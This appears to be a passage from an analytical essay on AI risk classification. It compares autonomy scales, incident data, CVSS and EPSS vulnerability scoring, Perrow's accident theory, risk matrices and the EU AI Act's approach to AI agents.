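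Incident counts can't replace this test because they don't account for the number of deployments. A database might list 19 incidents at level 2 and 82 at level 4. With 1,000 deployments at each level, the incident rates are 1.9 and 8.2 per cent, and level 4 looks over four times as dangerous. But if there were 10,000 deployments at level 4, its rate would be only 0.82 per cent, and it would look safer than level 2.

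Even the right number of deployments may not be enough. Here is the version with 1,000 at each level, split by sector:

| | Level 2: deployments | Level 2: incidents | Level 4: deployments | Level 4: incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 900 | 9 | 200 | 2 |
| Banking | 100 | 10 | 800 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19 | 1,000 | 82 |

At either autonomy level, 1 per cent of retail deployments and 10 per cent of banking deployments have an incident. The level predicts incidents only because banks use more level 4 agents than retailers do, so it doesn't improve a prediction that already accounts for sector.

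Autonomy may still cause harm even if measuring it doesn't improve predictions of harm. An agent that needs no approval can handle more cases and so make more mistakes. An analyst who adjusts for the number of cases removes that part of autonomy's effect. The adjustment is right for a forecaster who already knows the number of cases, but wrong for an owner who wants to know what would happen if the agent needed approval.

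### What incident data record

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw incident count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. Their example is US conversations in which someone seeks support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encourages the act or fails to discourage it. They found two reports of such conversations in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025.

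They then estimated the true numbers from OpenAI's published figures, user numbers and web traffic:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

So the harm grew while the chatbots became safer per conversation. This estimate depends on strong assumptions, such as that other companies' chatbots fail as often as ChatGPT. After roughly accounting for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use rose while harm per use fell at only 59 per cent. Still, judging by the database alone, chatbots would have seemed to be getting more dangerous.

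Reporting forms could in principle link incidents to the axes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's proposed form includes the system's autonomy, while the European Commission's focuses on identifying the product, including its version numbers and its ID in an EU database. With an autonomy field, analysts could count the incidents at each level but not the deployments that had none. Hindsight could also bias the ratings, because a person who knows that an agent has just lost a customer's money may rate it as more autonomous than they would have before the loss. The product ID may be more useful, since it could link incidents to a register that also includes systems without incidents. But such a register counts products, and the number of customers per product can vary widely.

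Companies' own disclosures contain even less information about harm. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to search 9,821 annual reports from UK listed companies for mentions of AI. Only seven of the reports disclosed a specific harm that AI had caused.

No study seems to have rated AI deployments for autonomy and then followed them to see which caused harm. Anthropic's scores for tool calls relate autonomy to risk scores assigned by a model, not to losses or injuries. The closest evidence is about older kinds of automation. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation. More automation improved performance while it worked, but when it failed, people who had relied on more of it tended to do worse, especially if it had been choosing actions as well as analysing information.

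If AI agents are similar, the relationship between autonomy and harm will vary. A level 4 refund agent may usually make fewer mistakes than a tired employee. But if a software update makes it approve every request, staff who have stopped paying attention may take days to notice. A higher autonomy level could then predict fewer wrongful refunds in most months but far more in the worst month.

### Software vulnerabilities

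Security teams have tested their own risk scores much more thoroughly, because they have data on outcomes. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 or more count as critical. A person rates each flaw on eight metrics, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much confidential data an attack would expose, and a formula turns the ratings into a score.

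#### How consistently people assign CVSS scores

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score four vulnerabilities each. For one metric, Scope, users had to judge whether an attack on one component affects resources beyond it. For each of the five vulnerabilities used to examine this metric, about 60 per cent of users answered no and 40 per cent yes. Finn's coefficient, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only 0.04 to 0.08 for these ratings.

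Some disagreements had an obvious source. For example, one flaw lets an attacker take over a computer when someone opens a malicious PDF file. About 60 per cent of users rated the attack as local, because the flaw is in a program on the computer, and 40 per cent rated it as a network attack, because the file usually arrives by email. The official guidance supports "local", but it is spread over several documents, and 30 per cent of the users had never read any of them. Users who consulted the documents while scoring were more accurate, but those with more years of experience were not.

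Nine months later, 59 of the users scored two of the same vulnerabilities again. Sixty-eight per cent put at least one into a different severity category, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed. Wunder and colleagues had deliberately chosen metrics and vulnerabilities that experts found troublesome, so ordinary scores are probably more consistent. Most participants knew about the problem, but about 80 per cent still found CVSS useful, and several valued it for telling customers how serious a vulnerability is.

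#### How well the scores predict attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Nobody chooses its weights by hand. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, trained its third version on records of past attacks, using 1,477 features of each flaw, such as its age, its vendor and whether anyone had published code to exploit it. They then compared it with CVSS on attacks in December 2022:

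| Fix every flaw with | Share of all flaws fixed | Share of exploited flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% |
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% |
| the highest EPSS scores | about 15% | 90.4% |

A team using CVSS would fix 82.1 per cent of the exploited flaws by fixing 58.1 per cent of all flaws. If it chose the same number of flaws at random, it would fix only about 58.1 per cent of the exploited ones, so CVSS predicts attacks to some extent. But a team using EPSS could reach the same coverage by fixing about an eighth as many flaws.

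The comparison is a little unfair to CVSS. FIRST, the organisation that maintains both systems, describes CVSS as a measure of severity and warns against using it as a measure of risk. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do. A hospital deciding whether to deal first with a likely but minor attack or an unlikely but disastrous one needs to know both likelihood and severity. EPSS also uses the CVSS metrics as inputs, so ratings that people chose for convenience can evidently help a forecast, even when the official formula for combining them predicts poorly.

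Jacobs and colleagues were testing their own model. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reports a newer test from outside the EPSS project. The test assumes a team that can examine only 5 per cent of new flaws, 30 days after publication, and counts how many of the flaws it picks joined the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days. Of the flaws published from mid-March to December 2025, 40 joined the catalogue in that time. Picking by EPSS score would have caught 16 of them, picking by CVSS score 5, and picking at random about 2. For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, EPSS would have caught 3 of 11 and CVSS 4.

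The 2026 result depends on how the team breaks ties. After higher-scoring flaws, the CVSS list had 589 places left for 1,434 flaws tied at 9.8. Depending on which of these the team picked, the list would have caught between 1 and 5 of the flaws that later entered the catalogue. But in 2025, even the luckiest choices among tied flaws would have raised the CVSS total to only 9. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue were on neither list. These results are for the fourth version of EPSS. A fifth came out on 15 June 2026, and Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes it as a 23 per cent improvement.

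Using several scoring systems together doesn't necessarily settle which flaws should rank highest. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compared four systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) reports that only five flaws were in the top 100 of every system. Four unrelated rankings would share about half a flaw on average, so the overlap was greater than chance but still small. Some disagreement is reasonable, because the systems are meant to measure different things.

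#### The same contest for AI agents

A regulator with 1,000 registered agents and time to inspect 50 could copy this design. One list would rank the agents by autonomy level, and the other by a simple product such as number of customers times largest possible payment. Inspectors who didn't know which list an agent came from would look for serious faults. They should also inspect some agents at random to estimate how many faults both lists missed.

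Ties would be a bigger problem than for CVSS, which has 101 possible scores. If 300 of the agents were at the highest of five levels, the level would barely help the regulator choose 50. The regulator also couldn't yet train an equivalent of EPSS. Jacobs and colleagues had 6.4 million observations of attempted attacks from sensors worldwide, but there is no comparable record of AI agents paying the wrong people.

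### Perrow's two axes

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow placed industries on a chart with two axes. Interactive complexity is how far a system's parts can affect one another in ways its operators don't expect. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, so that a problem spreads before anyone can stop it. Nuclear power plants are high on both, and Perrow argued that small failures in such systems will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however well people run them. Dams are tightly coupled but simple, while universities are complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom does serious damage to the others.

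Both ideas apply easily to AI agents. If the refund agent reads a stock list that another agent writes, and a third agent orders goods based on the refunds, one wrong entry in the list could lead to wrong refunds and orders across the shop overnight.

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that nobody had defined or measured the axes well enough to test Perrow's theory. Perrow had placed the industries on them by his own judgement. A defender can move a supposedly simple plant along the complexity axis after it has a strange accident, or say that a complex plant's accident with one obvious cause wasn't the kind the theory was about. Perrow accepted that most accidents come from the failure of a component rather than from unexpected combinations, so even a correct theory would explain only a small share of them.

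Others have tried to test Perrow's theory. Scott Sagan searched the history of US nuclear weapons for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many near-accidents, which fit the theory better than the rival view that well-run organisations can avoid accidents. But all his cases came from the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart, so they couldn't show that accidents are rarer in the other corners. Frederick Wolf came closer to a real test in 2001, when he constructed a measure of complexity for US oil refineries and compared it with records of accidental releases of hazardous substances. The more complex refineries had more releases. This supports the complexity axis within one industry, but it doesn't establish that refineries and universities can be placed on the same scale. Complex refineries are also often larger, with more to spill, so a convincing test has to compare plants of similar size.

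Wolf had to turn complexity into something he could calculate before he could test it, and most AI risk axes can't yet be calculated. Four decades after Perrow's book, safety engineers still use his two terms, which may well help them notice dangerous designs. AI axes could aid communication in the same way, but that is a weaker claim than saying that positions on the chart predict accidents.

### When a grid ranks risks wrongly

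Many organisations rate risks with a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. In a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such a grid can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one, even when everyone fills it in correctly.

Suppose the shop calls a loss unlikely if its chance in a year is below 50 per cent, and small if the amount is below 10,000 dollars. A risk is low if the loss is both unlikely and small, high if it is neither, and medium otherwise.

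| | Chance in a year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 45% | $9,000 | low | $4,050 |
| Agent B | 5% | $11,000 | medium | $550 |

Agent B gets the higher rating, although agent A will cost the shop over seven times as much on average. Even a business that rightly worries more about rare, large losses than about the average has little reason to rate B higher, because B's loss is only slightly larger than A's (11,000 dollars versus 9,000) and is nine times less likely.

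If most of the shop's agents resembled A or B, the matrix would do worse than a coin toss, because it would put the wrong agent first every time. Cox found that this can happen when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, as they often are, since businesses work harder to prevent large losses than small ones. Narrower bands would reduce the errors but not remove them, because two risks can always fall just on either side of a boundary.

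The shop can avoid the problem by multiplying the figures instead of the bands. Designers of AI frameworks can't do this if their axes have no units. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grid for efficacy, for example, combines bands of impact with types of environment. Nobody can calculate the quantity the grid is supposed to approximate, so nobody can tell how often it ranks two agents in the wrong order. The composite scores in some frameworks have the same difficulty.

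### Listed uses or graded axes?

A lawmaker can avoid grading deployments by listing the uses that need control. The EU AI Act mostly does this. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes two ways for a system to count as high-risk. It can be part of a product that EU safety law already covers, or it can have a use listed in an annex, such as helping judges interpret the law.

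The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) explains that an agent's obligations depend on its domain, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. In the paper's analysis, a customer-service agent that issues refunds mainly has transparency and data-protection duties under EU law, while an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, even if a manager approves every ranking and nobody approves the refunds. In that case, an autonomy scale would place the refund agent above the hiring agent. The Act's order seems better here, because a person can lose much more from being unfairly rejected for a job than from being unfairly refused a refund.

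Suppliers can also check a list before they build anything to see which rules will apply. An inspector can usually find out what an agent is for, although practitioners have trouble with some of the Act's questions. But lists go out of date. The European Commission can add uses to the annex only if it finds that they are at least as risky as those already there. Gasiola and colleagues report that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidance provides a method for calculating this.

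An exception reintroduces graded judgement. A supplier whose system has a listed use can still avoid the high-risk class by finding that the system poses no significant risk in practice. Gasiola and colleagues warn that leaving this assessment to companies invites "risk hacking", where a company chooses the method that gives the answer it wants. A law that relied wholly on graded axes would create this temptation for every deployment, because suppliers know more about their systems than regulators do and would have a reason to aim for the level just below the threshold.

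Engin and Hand still argue for tracking dimensions. Their best argument is that a system's role can change while its official purpose stays the same. For example, a bank may introduce a credit-scoring program as "decision support", with an employee making each decision. If employees come to trust the program and stop disagreeing with it, the program effectively decides who gets a loan, but its official category stays the same. Engin and Hand suggest tracking such shifts through observable signs, such as how often doctors override a diagnostic system, and increasing oversight when a sign crosses a threshold.

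The override rate is a good choice because staff can count it, but a falling rate is ambiguous. If the shop's managers used to reverse 8 per cent of the agent's proposed refunds and now reverse 1 per cent, either the agent has improved or the managers have stopped checking. The shop could find out which by adding a few clearly wrong proposals to the queue each week and counting how many the managers catch.

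Engin and Hand propose keeping risk classes like those of the AI Act to set the basic requirements, and using dimensions to adjust oversight within each class. They also warn that changing thresholds too often would leave companies unsure of their obligations. EU standards may end up taking a similar approach. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft standard on risk management requires companies to consider a system's level of autonomy when they assess its risks. Autonomy would then affect which precautions a company takes, but a disputed rating wouldn't decide whether the strictest rules apply. That seems sensible, since people can't yet measure autonomy well.

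### Tracking risks over time

A more modest advantage of fixed schemes is that people can count the same thing every year. Jaworski and Sutton sorted the AI risks in companies' annual reports into ten fixed categories. To check the categories, they had a language model generate its own labels for 100 passages about AI risk. It labelled 96 of them, using 107 different labels. Many were near-duplicates, such as "ai_fraud_exposure" and "genai_fraud_risk". With labels like these, a real increase in worries about fraud could go unnoticed because it would be split among a dozen labels, few of which would appear in two successive years.

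Jaworski and Sutton merged the 107 labels by hand into eight themes and found that their categories covered them all. This is reassuring about coverage, but four of the ten categories never came up in the sample. One of the four was information integrity, which covers misinformation and deepfakes. It also showed one of the most striking trends, with the number of annual reports mentioning it rising from 1 (0.1 per cent) in 2020 to 162 (10.4 per cent) in 2025.

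The labels were also fairly noisy. Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's choices among the ten categories with a person's. On average, only a third of the categories that either chose for a passage were chosen by both. If the model makes the same kinds of mistakes every year, they will mostly cancel out in a trend, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain a hundredfold rise. Comparisons between categories are much less reliable. In 2025, 25.7 per cent of reports mentioned cybersecurity risks from AI and 24.2 per cent mentioned operational ones, and slightly different instructions to the model could easily have reversed that order.
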